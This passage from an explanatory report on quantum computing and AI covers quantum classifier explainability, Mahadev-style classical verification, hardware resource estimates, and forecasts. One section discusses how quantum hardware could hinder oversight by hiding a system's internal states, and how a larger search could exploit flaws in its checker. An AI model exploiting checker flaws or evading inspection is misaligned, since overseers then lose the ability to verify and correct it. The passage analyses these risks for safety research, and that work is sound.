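For a picture, the same calculation produces a map of which regions counted for or against a class. Tongloy and Jomtarak measured such maps on an IBM quantum processor for 30 test pictures, dividing each into two-by-two blocks. The measured maps agreed well with the exact ones (correlation 0.88). In a simulated test, deleting the 5% of pixels with the highest evidence reduced accuracy from 73% to 9%, so the maps had identified pixels that mattered to the classifier. The maps also revealed a flaw in the data, a dark frame around pictures of one class that the classifier had used as a shortcut.

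The classifier was weak. On the processor it got 37.7% of 300 pictures right, where guessing would get 10%. The exact explanations also require that no trained classical network comes before or after the quantum circuit, which excludes many hybrid models. Tongloy and Jomtarak add that the exactness is a property of squared sums, not of quantum mechanics, so the same mathematics works for a classifier made of lenses and light.

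Another approach is to build a classical stand-in for a quantum model. Nair and Ferrie (2026), in *Local tensor-train surrogates for quantum learning models*, fit a compressed polynomial to the model's outputs near one input. Their main aim is to avoid paying for quantum hardware at every use, but researchers also use local stand-ins to explain classical models. With 20 input features, a polynomial of degree three in each feature would have about a trillion coefficients. The compressed version needs on the order of 8,000 if a moderate amount of compression is enough. The error can be much larger in the worst case, because part of the guaranteed bound grows as 1.51^N for N features, a factor of about 3,800 for 20 features and nearly 10^18 for 100. The stand-in also covers only a small region, so it may explain one decision but not the whole model.

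Gili and Bradshaw (2026), in *Inherent interpretability provides inherent value in quantum machine learning*, would rather build models whose structure people understand from the start. One approach they endorse is to design circuits that respect a known symmetry. For example, if rotating a picture should not change its label, the designer can build that rule into the circuit, so users know something about the model's behaviour before training. Gil-Fuster and colleagues likewise see the field's lack of useful applications as an opportunity, since there are not yet any powerful but opaque quantum models to displace. But they acknowledge that restricting a model to an interpretable form can limit what it can do, so removing the opacity might also remove a quantum advantage.

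Other recent work mostly adapts classical tools. *Component Based Quantum Machine Learning Explainability* (2025) applies them to the separate parts of a quantum model, and *IQNN-CS* (2025) proposes an interpretable quantum network for credit scoring. *Explainable quantum regression algorithm with encoded data structure* (2026) describes a hybrid method, meant to be interpretable by construction, for predicting numerical values.

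It is also harder to work out how much credit each training example deserves for a model's performance when the data come from quantum experiments. *Shapley Valuation of Finite-Copy Quantum Data Depends on Physical Access* (2026) describes a test with simulated six-site magnets in which the credit given to the same examples changed with how the learner was allowed to measure them.

The experiments so far used models small enough for a classical computer to simulate, so researchers could inspect them in full. Black-box methods should still work on larger models, but they reveal less than researchers can learn by looking inside a neural network. Developers can check a quantum classifier as easily as a classical one, by measuring its accuracy on labelled examples. Training a classifier by quantum oracle sketching also produces a classical record that a classical computer can use to make the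 predictions.

### Checking an answer that no classical computer can reproduce

Some quantum results are easy to check, such as the factors found by Shor's algorithm, which anyone can multiply together. A simulation of a material is harder to check, because the result may be a single number, such as an energy, that a classical computer might need longer than the age of the universe to calculate. If an AI system that designs materials used such a simulation to evaluate candidates, an error in the simulation would distort the whole search. Developers could make and test the winning material in a laboratory, but they would not notice a good candidate that the simulation had wrongly rejected.

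Researchers could check a quantum simulation by running small cases that a classical computer can reproduce, or by repeating the simulation on a quantum computer of a different design. Neither method helps much against an error that appears only in the large case and affects both quantum computers. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) presents a much stronger method, in which a classical computer checks the result by sending the quantum computer a series of challenges and testing its responses. The method works for any yes-or-no question that a quantum computer can answer efficiently. To check an energy, researchers might test whether it is below one value, then below another, and so on.

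The protocol first turns the question into one about the energy of a many-qubit state. If the answer is "yes", some state has low energy, and if it is "no", every state has high energy. The quantum computer can prove a "yes" by preparing a low-energy state. Estimating its energy takes only two kinds of measurement on each qubit: a direct one, or one after a Hadamard step. The classical computer can't make these measurements, and a faulty or dishonest quantum computer could report false results. Mahadev's protocol prevents this in four messages:

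1. The classical computer secretly chooses one of the two measurements for each qubit. It sends a mathematical function for each, keeping a secret key to that function.
2. The quantum computer prepares its state, applies the functions in superposition and reports their outputs. This commits it to a particular state.
3. The classical computer decides at random whether to test the commitment or ask for the measurements.
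4. The quantum computer replies, and the classical computer uses its secret keys to check or decode the reply.

If the classical computer chooses the Hadamard measurement, the function produces each output from two different inputs, x₀ and x₁. A qubit with amplitudes α and β then ends up in the state α|0⟩|x₀⟩ + β|1⟩|x₁⟩. The quantum computer holds both inputs in superposition but can't compute both, while the classical computer can, using its key. If the classical computer chooses the direct measurement, each output comes from only one input, so the reported output determines whether the qubit is 0 or 1. The quantum computer can't distinguish the two kinds of function, so it can't determine which answers it could safely falsify.

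*Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) restates the guarantee that if the true answer is "no", an efficient quantum computer has only a negligible chance of convincing the classical computer that it is "yes". The guarantee covers only whether the answer is correct for the program that ran. It doesn't explain the answer or show whether the program was a good model of the material.

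It also assumes that quantum computers can't efficiently solve learning with errors, the problem of recovering secret numbers from many equations that each contain a small error. Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November 2026 attacks some structured versions of this problem. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic found no better attack on the unstructured version. Mahadev's construction uses the unstructured version, so its assumption still stands. Anyone who wanted to make the protocol more efficient by using structured versions would now have to be more careful.

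The protocol needs far more from the quantum computer than the original computation does. Each qubit of the state needs a register for the function's inputs, long enough that nobody can guess them, and the computer has to keep all the registers until the third message arrives. If each register had 100 qubits, a 1,000-qubit state would need another 100,000. The usual way of translating the computation into an energy question also adds roughly one qubit to the state for every gate. A simulation with a billion gates would therefore need about a billion logical qubits, plus the registers, and it would take many repetitions to estimate the energy precisely enough.

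Later protocols reduce some of these requirements. *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019) removes the back-and-forth after an initial setup, and *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations in Linear Time* (2022) keeps the running time proportional to the size of the computation. Verification is therefore possible in theory, but for early machines, laboratory tests and comparisons between machines look far more practical.

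### Quantum computing as an accelerator

Sevilla and Moreno base their analysis of AI alignment on three rules of thumb. The first, "quantum speedup", is that quantum computers are at most exponentially faster than classical ones and usually only quadratically faster. The second, "quantum obfuscation", is that there is no efficient way to read a quantum computer's state while it runs. The third, "quantum isolation", is that a quantum computer can't interact with the outside world without losing at least part of its superposition.

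Sevilla and Moreno conclude from the first rule that alignment researchers can treat a quantum computer as an accelerator for known kinds of algorithm. They considered the main obstacle in alignment to be turning vague problems into precise ones, and in the cases they knew of, quantum computing had not helped anyone do that. Much alignment research tries to design systems that have no incentive to behave badly, and that work can proceed as if the system ran on a very fast classical computer. Sevilla and Moreno would not call a design safe if its safety depended on the system lacking computing power.

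Sevilla and Moreno's possible exceptions concern the oversight of running systems. Some proposed safeguards depend on inspecting a system's internal state, which quantum hardware would obstruct. Others might benefit, for example if the overseer had a quantum computer and the supervised system did not. Isolating a system does not automatically make it safe, because it can still affect the outside world if it gives up part of its superposition. Sevilla and Moreno did not expect any of these exceptions to matter much at the time.

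Developers may be able to oversee a quantum search even if they can't read its quantum states. They can try to understand how a program will behave before it runs, build monitoring into it, and record its inputs and outputs. This argument is convincing when a classical AI calls a quantum computer for one part of a job, because the request and the result are both ordinary data. Developers can log both, limit what the AI may request, and test the result before anything acts on it.

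The reply is weaker for an agent that runs entirely on quantum hardware. Researchers who study neural networks do read internal states, and some hope to detect bad intentions that way before they affect behaviour. They could not use most of that method if the agent were too large to simulate. But the earlier neural-network calculations put such an agent very far off, and no one has shown that it would be better than a classical one.

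### From more search to less understanding

If raw search took less compute, AI could well become more opaque, as Sevilla and Moreno suggested, because developers would have less need to understand a problem and a larger search could exploit more flaws in the checker.

A quantum search could leave only a small amount unexplained, though. Grover's algorithm can settle 80 yes-or-no choices in about a trillion rounds, and those choices fit into ten bytes. A language model with a billion eight-bit weights contains a billion bytes that training produced and nobody designed. Small objects can still be hard to understand, and mathematicians may need years to analyse a program of a few dozen bits. But people could at least list every choice the search had settled and try changing each one to see the effect.

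Developers can also include a crude test of readability in the checker, such as a limit on the length of a proof. Suppose one in 100 otherwise acceptable candidates passes this test. A blind classical search then takes about 100 times as long, while a quantum search takes about ten times as long, because ten is the square root of 100. Requiring an answer that people can read therefore slows a quantum search by a smaller factor, provided that someone can write a test for readability.

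Any loss of transparency also depends on what the search would replace. Much of today's AI comes from training large networks, not from designs that engineers worked out from first principles. If a quantum search found a short program that did the same job as a network, people would probably understand the program better than the network. AI on classical hardware is also becoming less transparent. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

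## The machine such a search needs, and the machines of 2026

In 2026 an IBM machine finished a calculation that leading classical methods could not finish in a reasonable time, but the researchers chose it for its difficulty, not its usefulness. Chemistry and code-breaking would take millions of times as many Toffoli gates. A search with a quadratic speedup would need over a hundred times more than those tasks to match one core of an ordinary processor.

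### What each task requires

The least demanding goal is to beat classical computers at a single problem of any kind. IBM (2026) announced in July that it had done this with the University of Chicago, using 70 logical qubits. The task was a variant of random circuit sampling, in which a computer runs a random-looking circuit and returns samples of its output. The variant adds structure that lets researchers detect errors and put a lower limit on how accurately the machine ran. The circuit had 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, equivalent to about 117 Toffoli gates, and the task took about 15 minutes.

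In chemistry, the standard test is to calculate the lowest energy of FeMoco, the cluster of atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into a usable form. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) puts the requirement at 1,459 logical qubits and about a billion Toffoli gates. The number of physical qubits needed depends on how long the user is willing to wait. For a smaller version of the problem, *A Denser Planar Surface Code* (Low, Huggins and colleagues, 2026) estimates just under a month with 89,000 physical qubits, or 1.1 hours with 1.1 million. For a larger version, *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) gives about eight hours with 4.4 million.

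More specialized hardware could be much smaller. A "cat qubit" is a superconducting circuit that strongly suppresses one of the two main types of error, so a simpler code can correct the other. In *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) estimate that 6,808 cat qubits could solve the smaller FeMoco problem in 23.6 hours. This assumes that the suppressed error happens about once in 10^16 operations. If it happens once in 10^11, the estimate rises to about 12,000 cat qubits.

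According to Kroell and colleagues, a classical calculation had solved the smaller version of this test by 2019, and another reached roughly the required accuracy on the larger version in 2026, though without a formal limit on its error. They therefore treat FeMoco as a way to compare quantum designs, not as a demonstration of quantum advantage.

Breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, has become much less demanding. The 2025 design in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* needs about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.4 billion Toffoli gates. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cuts the gates to 978 million but uses more logical qubits, 2,433. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) estimates that the attack would take 2.66 days with one million physical qubits, or 16.2 hours with 3.18 million.

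Li and colleagues got their result from an AI search on classical hardware. A language model helped redesign the circuit, and programs checked the redesigns. The largest saving came from using one table lookup for as many as 24 prime numbers, whereas the 2025 design repeats the lookup for each of about 20,000. To save qubits, the new circuit also uses smaller registers, which have about a one in ten billion chance of overflowing. Random tests would almost never catch an overflow, so the team calculated an upper limit on its probability instead.

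The annealing example of Babbush and colleagues gives a comparable requirement for search. To break even with one classical core, the quantum computer has to make about 63 million calls of 2,600 Toffoli gates each, or 1.6 × 10^11 gates in sequence. It needs at least 512 logical qubits to hold the spins. At a code distance of 30, each logical qubit takes about 1,800 physical qubits, so the machine would need over a million physical qubits, including one factory for resource states.

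| Task | Logical qubits | Gates | Running time | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat classical computers at a chosen problem | 70 | 468 T gates | 15 minutes | An existing IBM machine |
| Calculate the energy of FeMoco | About 1,500 | About 1 billion Toffoli | From 1.1 hours to a month (smaller version) | From 1.1 million down to 89,000 |
| Break RSA-2048 | About 2,400 | About 1 billion Toffoli | 16 hours or 2.7 days | 3.2 million or 1 million |
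| Annealing search, to match one core | At least 512 | 160 billion Toffoli | 320 days | Over 1 million |
| Annealing search, to match 1,000 cores | At least 512 | 160 trillion Toffoli | 880 years | Over 1 million |

A machine that could break RSA-2048 in under three days would therefore be about the right size for the annealing search, but it would have to run for most of a year without a serious error.

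Interruptions also hurt code-breaking less than they hurt Grover search. The 2025 design divides its 6.4 billion gates among about nine runs of 700 million. If a Grover search divided its rounds evenly among nine runs, it would cover only a ninth as many candidates, because the number of candidates each run covers grows with the square of its length.

### How large a computation today's machines can run

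Proctor and colleagues tested four leading machines with the same benchmark. They ran random circuits of many sizes and recorded the largest that each machine completed with acceptable accuracy. A circuit's size is the number of single-qubit rotations plus twice the number of two-qubit gates. To exclude circuits that a classical computer could easily simulate, they scored only circuits with between w² and w³ operations on w qubits.

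| Machine | Type | Physical qubits | Largest circuit (operations) | Qubits in that circuit | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | Superconducting | 105 | 216 | 6 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | Superconducting | 156 | 204 | 6 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum H2-1 | Trapped ions | 56 | 1,320 | 12 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios | Trapped ions | 98 | 1,504 | 16 | 303 |
| Helios, using logical qubits | Trapped ions | 98 | 40 | 4 | 4.9 |

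Willow has 105 qubits, but its best result used only six. On a superconducting chip each qubit interacts directly with only a few neighbours, so an operation on two distant qubits takes extra gates, each of which can fail. Trapped ions largely avoid this problem because they can move next to one another. IBM's sampling experiment was far larger than its benchmark score suggests, probably because its circuits had a structure suited to catching errors, while the benchmark uses random ones. The comparison included no neutral-atom or photonic machines.

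On the same scale, Proctor and colleagues estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 250 million operations and simulating FeMoco 340 million, roughly five orders of magnitude more than today's machines can complete. If the number of operations needed grows in proportion to the number of Toffoli gates, the annealing search needs about 60 billion, or 40 million times as many as Helios can complete.

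Better physical qubits will not be enough without error correction. An uncorrected machine whose gates fail once in 1,000 attempts can complete only about 500 operations, however many qubits it has. Proctor and colleagues would be surprised if a machine without error correction got much beyond 10,000 operations.

Error correction removes this limit, but at first it reduces the number of operations a machine can complete. Helios completed 1,504 operations with physical qubits and only 40 with logical qubits, although the team chose a simple code and did not try to maximize the score. The team estimated that a superconducting machine with 50,000 physical qubits, and gates that fail once in 1,000 attempts, would reach about 270,000 operations, which is still almost a thousand times too few to break RSA-2048.

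### Logical qubits at the end of 2026

The best logical qubits are improving quickly. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored one logical qubit in 73 of Helios's physical qubits. It failed about five times in a million rounds of error correction, which Quantinuum announced as a world record. Smaller codes, with 37 and 13 physical qubits, failed about 38 and 550 times in a million, so each increase in size reduced errors roughly twelvefold. The lowest rate rests on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds, and the true rate could easily be double or half that.

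A code that packs in more logical qubits also worked on Helios. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes a block of 20 physical qubits that stores two logical qubits. Each logical qubit failed about 46 times per million rounds. Discarding the most doubtful 0.4% of runs reduced this to about nine per million, with a large uncertainty.

These rates are for storage, and computing is harder. With the 37-qubit code, Lavasani and colleagues measured about one failure per 14,000 two-qubit logical gates. These were simple gates that the code performs directly, unlike Toffoli gates. Helios did not have enough qubits to repeat the test with the 73-qubit code.

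The annealing search would need far more reliable logical qubits. At 165 rounds of error correction per Toffoli gate, it takes about 2.7 × 10^13 rounds, and at least 512 logical qubits have to work without failing throughout. Each could fail no more than about once in 10^16 rounds. If errors kept falling twelvefold with each increase in code size, about 1,100 physical qubits per logical qubit would roughly achieve that rate. The experiment tested two such increases, and reaching that size would take ten more.

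The machine must also find errors in a long computation while it is still running. Lavasani and colleagues decoded theirs after the run. In December 2026, Quantinuum announced a computation on logical qubits in which a GPU decoded errors in time to guide seven decisions during the run. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*, a press release republished by Rehman (2026), reports that in a separate test, GPU decoding reduced the logical error rate from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations. At the lower rate, a computation has an even chance of completing about 96 layers without an error, compared with about six at the higher rate.

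Neutral-atom machines have reached similar milestones more recently. Atom Computing ran repeated rounds of error correction in June 2026, and logical errors fell as it used more atoms, according to Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026). In September, Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but Ivezic explains in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (2026) that its code can detect errors but not correct them.

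When such a code detects an error, operators usually discard the run and start again. This works for short circuits but not for long searches. If each round of a Grover search had a 1% chance of triggering a restart, only about one attempt in 23,000 would get through 1,000 rounds, and a search over 40 yes-or-no choices needs about 820,000 rounds. Readers therefore learn little from a headline count of logical qubits unless they also know whether the code corrects errors and how many operations the qubits survive.

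### Grover's algorithm on three logical qubits

*Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* (Butt, Pogorelov and colleagues, 2025) reports a run of Grover's algorithm on three logical qubits. The team, based in Innsbruck, Aachen and Jülich, encoded the qubits in eight trapped ions and used further ions as helpers. Three qubits give eight candidates, and the checker accepted two, 011 and 101. The experimenters had to build these answers into the checker's circuit, so they could not learn anything new from the search.

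A perfect machine should find an acceptable candidate with certainty in a single round, because a quarter of the candidates are acceptable. The experiment found one 40% of the time (± 4 percentage points). A random guess would succeed 25% of the time. The best classical strategy with one call to the checker is to test one candidate and, if it fails, guess among the other seven. This succeeds about 46% of the time (2/8 + 6/8 × 2/7), slightly more often than the quantum computer did.

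Discarding runs in which the code detected an error improved the result. In a separate test of a single logical Hadamard step, only 10% of runs passed the checks. The step used 26 two-qubit gates, which had to run one after another at 350 microseconds each and took about nine milliseconds in total.

Better hardware should be able to beat the classical strategy. Butt and colleagues calculated that lowering the error rate of two-qubit gates from 2.5% to 1.5% would raise the success rate to about 52%. Doubling how long idle ions keep their state would raise it to about 67%. Other ion-trap experiments had already achieved both improvements, and Helios is considerably more accurate than the machine in this experiment.

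Eight candidates are too few to show a square-root speedup, which appears only as the number of rounds grows. The experiment showed that logical qubits can carry out every step of the algorithm. Researchers still use searches of this size to test error-handling methods. *Universal Weakly Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation via Code Switching* (2026), for example, simulates a search over the same eight candidates with the same two answers.

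### Why speed matters more than the number of qubits

If a quantum computer is 100 times slower, factoring a number takes 100 times longer, but the answer may still be useful. A search with a quadratic speedup would have to run 10,000 (100²) times longer to catch up with a classical computer.

The table shows this for three speeds. The first comes from the cat-qubit design, which takes 23.6 hours for two billion Toffoli gates, or about 42 microseconds per gate. The other two are Babbush and colleagues' estimates for superconducting qubits and trapped ions.

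| Time per Toffoli gate | One billion gates in sequence, as in code-breaking | Annealing search, to match one core |
|---|---|---|
| 42 microseconds (cat qubits) | 12 hours | 20 days |
| 170 microseconds (superconducting) | 2 days | 320 days |
| 17 milliseconds (trapped ions) | 200 days | 8,800 years |

The estimate for ions assumes 10,000 rounds of error correction per second, a goal that Babbush and colleagues called ambitious but attainable in 2021. Helios is still much slower. The fastest decoders that Lavasani and colleagues tested need a few hundred microseconds per round, which is about ten times faster than Helios, so a round on Helios must take a few milliseconds.

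McArdle and colleagues found that the neutral-atom design for code-breaking was only 18 times slower overall. Even that slowdown would be a serious disadvantage in search, because the search would take 324 times longer to break even.

Extra qubits help less. Running blind searches in parallel speeds them up only by the square root of the number of machines, and using the qubits to speed up a single computation brings diminishing returns. Low and colleagues estimate that going from 200,000 to 1.1 million physical qubits would cut the running time of a FeMoco calculation from just under a day to 1.1 hours, while going on to two million would cut it only to 48 minutes.

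The machines that currently run the largest circuits are therefore not the best candidates for search. Helios completes circuits about seven times as large as those Willow completes, but Willow performs about 66,000 times as many operations per second. Proctor and colleagues find that today's physical qubits are fast enough, or nearly so, for RSA-2048 and FeMoco, where a running time of a few days is acceptable. They find that the obstacle for those problems is the size of the computation. For search, both size and speed are obstacles, and error correction makes every step slower.

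### What the makers promised, and what they promise now

IBM aimed to demonstrate quantum advantage by 2026. Vellante (2026), in *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry*, reports that most people accept that it has done so. IBM could choose the problem, so meeting the goal is good evidence of progress in hardware but not of usefulness. IBM next aims to show an impact on industry by 2028, provided that business researchers and experts in classical and quantum computing work together. Vellante thinks this impact is still years away.

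Quantinuum promises a fault-tolerant quantum computer, Apollo, by 2029. The term "fault-tolerant" covers machines with very different capabilities. A machine that could reliably run a million Toffoli gates would qualify and would be far ahead of anything in 2026, but it could make only about 385 of the annealing search's 63 million calls.

Proctor and colleagues estimate that benchmark scores have doubled about every 1.4 years for Quantinuum's machines and every 2.1 years for IBM's. In their roadmaps, some companies expect machines that transform science by the early 2030s, which would require progress about four times as fast as in the past. Error correction could make that pace possible, because it removes the limit that physical errors set.

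The annealing search needs about eight more doublings than RSA-2048. Those doublings would take about 11 years at Quantinuum's past rate, or just under three at four times that rate. These figures cover only the size of the computation. The machine would also need faster gates to finish the search in a reasonable time.

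## Forecasts, and whether advanced AI comes before or after useful quantum hardware

Few people forecast when quantum computers will be useful for AI search. Most forecasts about quantum computers concern code-breaking, because governments and companies need to know how long their encryption will stay secure. These forecasts are a useful starting point, since a quantum computer that beats classical computers at search would probably have to be more powerful than one that breaks codes.

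### When experts expect code-breaking

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian non-profit, has surveyed quantum experts every year since 2019. The main question is always how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer that can factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in under 24 hours. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, published in March 2026, gives the answers of 26 experts. On average, they put the probability at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within 15.

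The averages are ranges because the experts choose from broad bands, such as 30% to 70%. The lower figure averages the bottoms of the chosen bands, and the upper figure averages the tops. The averages don't show how widely the experts disagree. Counts in a commentary by Ivezic (2026) imply that seven experts put the ten-year probability at 5% or less and six put it above 70%.

The upper ten-year figure has risen with each recent survey. It was 27% in 2022 (Global Risk Institute, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary*), 31% in 2023 and 34% in 2024 (Mosca and Piani, 2024, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*), and 49% in 2025. Part of the increase comes from the passage of time, because each year's ten-year window ends a year later. Experts who never changed their minds about the date would still give a higher figure each year.

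Ivezic also notes that the panel shrank from 37 experts in 2023 to 26 in 2025, so two or three people changing their answers could noticeably shift the average. But such a small number of changes can't explain all of the latest increase. When one of 26 experts moves up by one band, the upper average rises by at most 1.5 percentage points, so a 15-point rise would take about ten such moves. A different mix of respondents could account for some of the increase.

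The survey also closed before researchers published several designs that need far fewer qubits, including the Pinnacle Architecture, with 100,000 physical qubits, and the neutral-atom design, with as few as 10,000, so the same experts might give higher figures today. None of the 26 was based in China, which the report describes as the most likely challenger to North America's lead.

Other forecasts are broadly similar. Ivezic cites an estimate by Germany's information security agency, the BSI, that a code-breaking machine will arrive within 15 years, or possibly ten if newer error-correcting codes work well. In early 2026, prices on the prediction market Kalshi implied a roughly 40% chance of a "useful" quantum computer by 2030. That is much higher than the 2024 survey's upper estimate of 14% for code-breaking within five years, but a computer could be useful long before it could break RSA-2048.

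### Deadlines are not forecasts

Governments are replacing vulnerable encryption with post-quantum cryptography, which they expect to resist quantum computers. In June 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to make the change in their most important systems. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives the deadlines as the end of 2030 for exchanging encryption keys and the end of 2031 for digital signatures. The previous target was 2035, according to *Trump Quantum Orders Set 2031 Deadline, Cite 'Harvest Now' Threat* (Kim, 2026). The law firm Skadden (2026) describes similar deadlines for all US military systems.

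Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for moving to quantum-resistant encryption, and Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish the move by 2029. Coker adds that Microsoft and others have warned that a code-breaking quantum computer could appear within five years.

These deadlines allow for attackers who record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once the hardware exists, so they shouldn't be read as predictions of when it will arrive. Mosca's rule is that an organization has a problem if the time it takes to replace its encryption, plus the time its data must stay secret, is longer than the time until a code-breaking machine arrives. If replacement takes five years and the data must stay secret for ten, the organization should start 15 years before the machine arrives. A government might therefore set a deadline of 2030 even if it thought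 a code-breaking machine by 2035 was unlikely.

Some government programmes set targets for the machines themselves. A second order from June 2026 calls for a large-scale quantum computer, according to Stimers (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. Particle.news' *Trump Orders Faster Quantum Build and Tighter Post‑Quantum Deadlines* (2026) describes the aim as a "scientifically relevant" machine by 2028. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is assessing whether any company can, by 2033, build a quantum computer whose results are worth more than it costs to run. That test is more relevant to AI developers, although a machine could pass it by being useful only for chemistry.

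### From a code-breaking date to a search date

The survey's definition provides a basis for estimating what such a machine could do for search. The circuit by Li and colleagues breaks RSA-2048 with about a billion Toffoli gates. If the gates ran one after another, finishing in 24 hours would allow about 86 microseconds per gate.

At that speed, the annealing search of Babbush and colleagues would break even with a single classical core after about 83 days, and with 1,000 cores after about 230 years. So the first machine to meet the survey's definition would be of little use for this search, even if it could run that long without a serious error.

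The gap between the two dates could also widen, because designs with fewer but slower qubits may bring code-breaking forward without helping search much.

### Forecasts about quantum computing in AI

The most careful forecast specifically about AI comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that quantum computers would need a major breakthrough to have a meaningful effect on deep learning in "the coming decade or two". Without one, that effect would not come before about 2035 to 2045. They extrapolated trends in superconducting hardware. Their forecast covers training and running neural networks as well as search.

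*Quantum Event Horizon*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, makes the far bolder prediction that AI agents will become "quantum-AI agents within 3 to 5 years", able to break classical encryption and run quantum simulations. The post gives no calculation or estimate of the hardware required. It also treats combining AI with quantum computing as necessary for human-level AI, without naming an algorithm that would make it so.

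AI agents could well be sending jobs to quantum computers within five years, since a language model can already send a job to a cloud service. That would satisfy a loose reading of the prediction but wouldn't let the agent search more. Experts consider it possible but unlikely that quantum computers will break encryption within five years. Neither hardware trends nor known algorithms suggest the progress needed for a quantum agent to outperform classical AI.

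### Which comes first

In a discussion of the paper he wrote with Moreno, Sevilla said the subject would deserve much more work only if people got quantum computers before transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) and quantum computing was a core component of that AI. He and Moreno had written the paper because they disagreed about whether alignment research would still be useful if advanced AI depended on quantum hardware.

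AI forecasts published in 2026 range from about three years away to mid-century, partly because they concern different milestones. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, it will probably come before even a code-breaking quantum computer. If it arrives around 2050, the code-breaking machine will probably come first. In the latest survey, 92% of the experts gave such a machine at least a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Even then, quantum computers might not yet be useful for AI, because the range from Gundlach and colleagues extends to about 2045, and they did not predict that quantum computers would become useful then.

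The condition that quantum computing be a core component looks harder to meet. As evidence against it, Sevilla's report *Quantum Computing* notes that the brain does not seem to use quantum speedups. This shows that general intelligence does not need them, but it's weak evidence about whether they would help, since evolution could hardly have produced a machine that must run near absolute zero. The overhead of running a neural network on error-corrected hardware is a much stronger reason for doubt.

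If transformative AI comes first, it will run on classical chips, and later quantum computers will have to compete with it. The learned models that guide search will probably be much better by then than they are today, so amplitude amplification would add less. The most urgent questions about whether advanced AI is safe would also arise while researchers could still read its internal states. AI systems might then help build quantum computers for chemistry or for problems with special structure.

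If quantum computers arrive before advanced AI but are not central to it, they would mainly affect encryption and scientific simulation. AI developers might use simulated data about molecules to train better guides and checkers, which would still run on classical computers.

The original claim matters most if quantum computers come first and become central. Sevilla expects they would then have "profound political implications". Because the hardware needs extreme physical conditions, he thinks a few large companies would run it and sell access through the cloud, which would make the machines relatively easy to track and regulate. Large refrigerated facilities are easier for a regulator to find than copies of a program. But most trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines need far less cooling than superconducting ones, so tracking might be harder than he assumed.

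Sevilla also compares the arrival of quantum computing to a "compute overhang", in which developers suddenly gain a large amount of computing power that existing AI methods can use. A sudden jump seems unlikely for search, because the first machines able to run a long Grover search would still be slower than a classical cluster on most problems and would overtake it one kind of problem at a time. A new algorithm with an exponential speedup on an important AI task could bring sudden gains as soon as a large enough machine ran it.

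### AI that improves quantum computers

AI could bring all of these dates forward, for example by improving decoders. In 2024 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaQubit, a neural-network decoder. On data from Google's Sycamore processor, it made about 6% fewer errors than a very accurate but slow method and about 30% fewer than a faster one.

A better decoder lets a machine reach the same reliability with fewer physical qubits, but the decoder has to keep up with the hardware. The first AlphaQubit was too slow for a superconducting chip. A successor, announced in 2025, can decode a surface code of distance 11 in less than a microsecond per round. Neural decoders are already useful engineering tools, but the annealing search needs a distance of about 30, so they still have to improve.

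AI can also look for new error-correcting codes. In 2024, Jan Olle and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent to find a code together with the circuit that encodes it, for a given set of gates and pattern of errors. It found codes with up to 25 physical qubits and a distance of 5. These codes are small, but an agent that adapts codes to a particular machine's weaknesses could find ones that need fewer qubits than a general-purpose design.

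### Agents that rediscover known algorithms

Kerenidis and Cherrat (2025), in *Quantum Agents for Algorithmic Discovery*, tried to find quantum algorithms using an agent that is itself a quantum circuit with adjustable gates. The agent receives a single score based on the measured results and adjusts its gates to raise that score. The researchers did not show it any known solution.

For search, the agent learned to begin with an equal superposition and then apply an operation like the reflection in Grover's algorithm. It also learned efficient circuits for the quantum Fourier transform, which Shor's algorithm uses. In other tests, agents found the best strategies for several games played with quantum states, including the best way to cheat in a remote coin-tossing protocol.

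All of this was done on simulators with a few qubits, and each training run took less than ten minutes. The results show that trial and error can find the right pattern when the problem is small and success is easy to score. People then recognized the pattern and extended it to larger problems. The theorem of Bennett and colleagues rules out a faster blind search, so the agents could not have found one.

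Finding something new would be harder. The designers also chose circuits suited to the tasks, and small examples can be misleading about how an algorithm behaves on large ones. Kerenidis and Cherrat expect agents working on larger problems to need quantum hardware to calculate their scores, because classical simulation would take too long. In that case, this kind of discovery would speed up only after quantum hardware had improved.

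### The lattice algorithm

Language models have instead reasoned about the mathematics and proved that an algorithm works. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that an unreleased Claude model had found for some of the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the security of this cryptography depends on how hard it is to find certain points in the grid.

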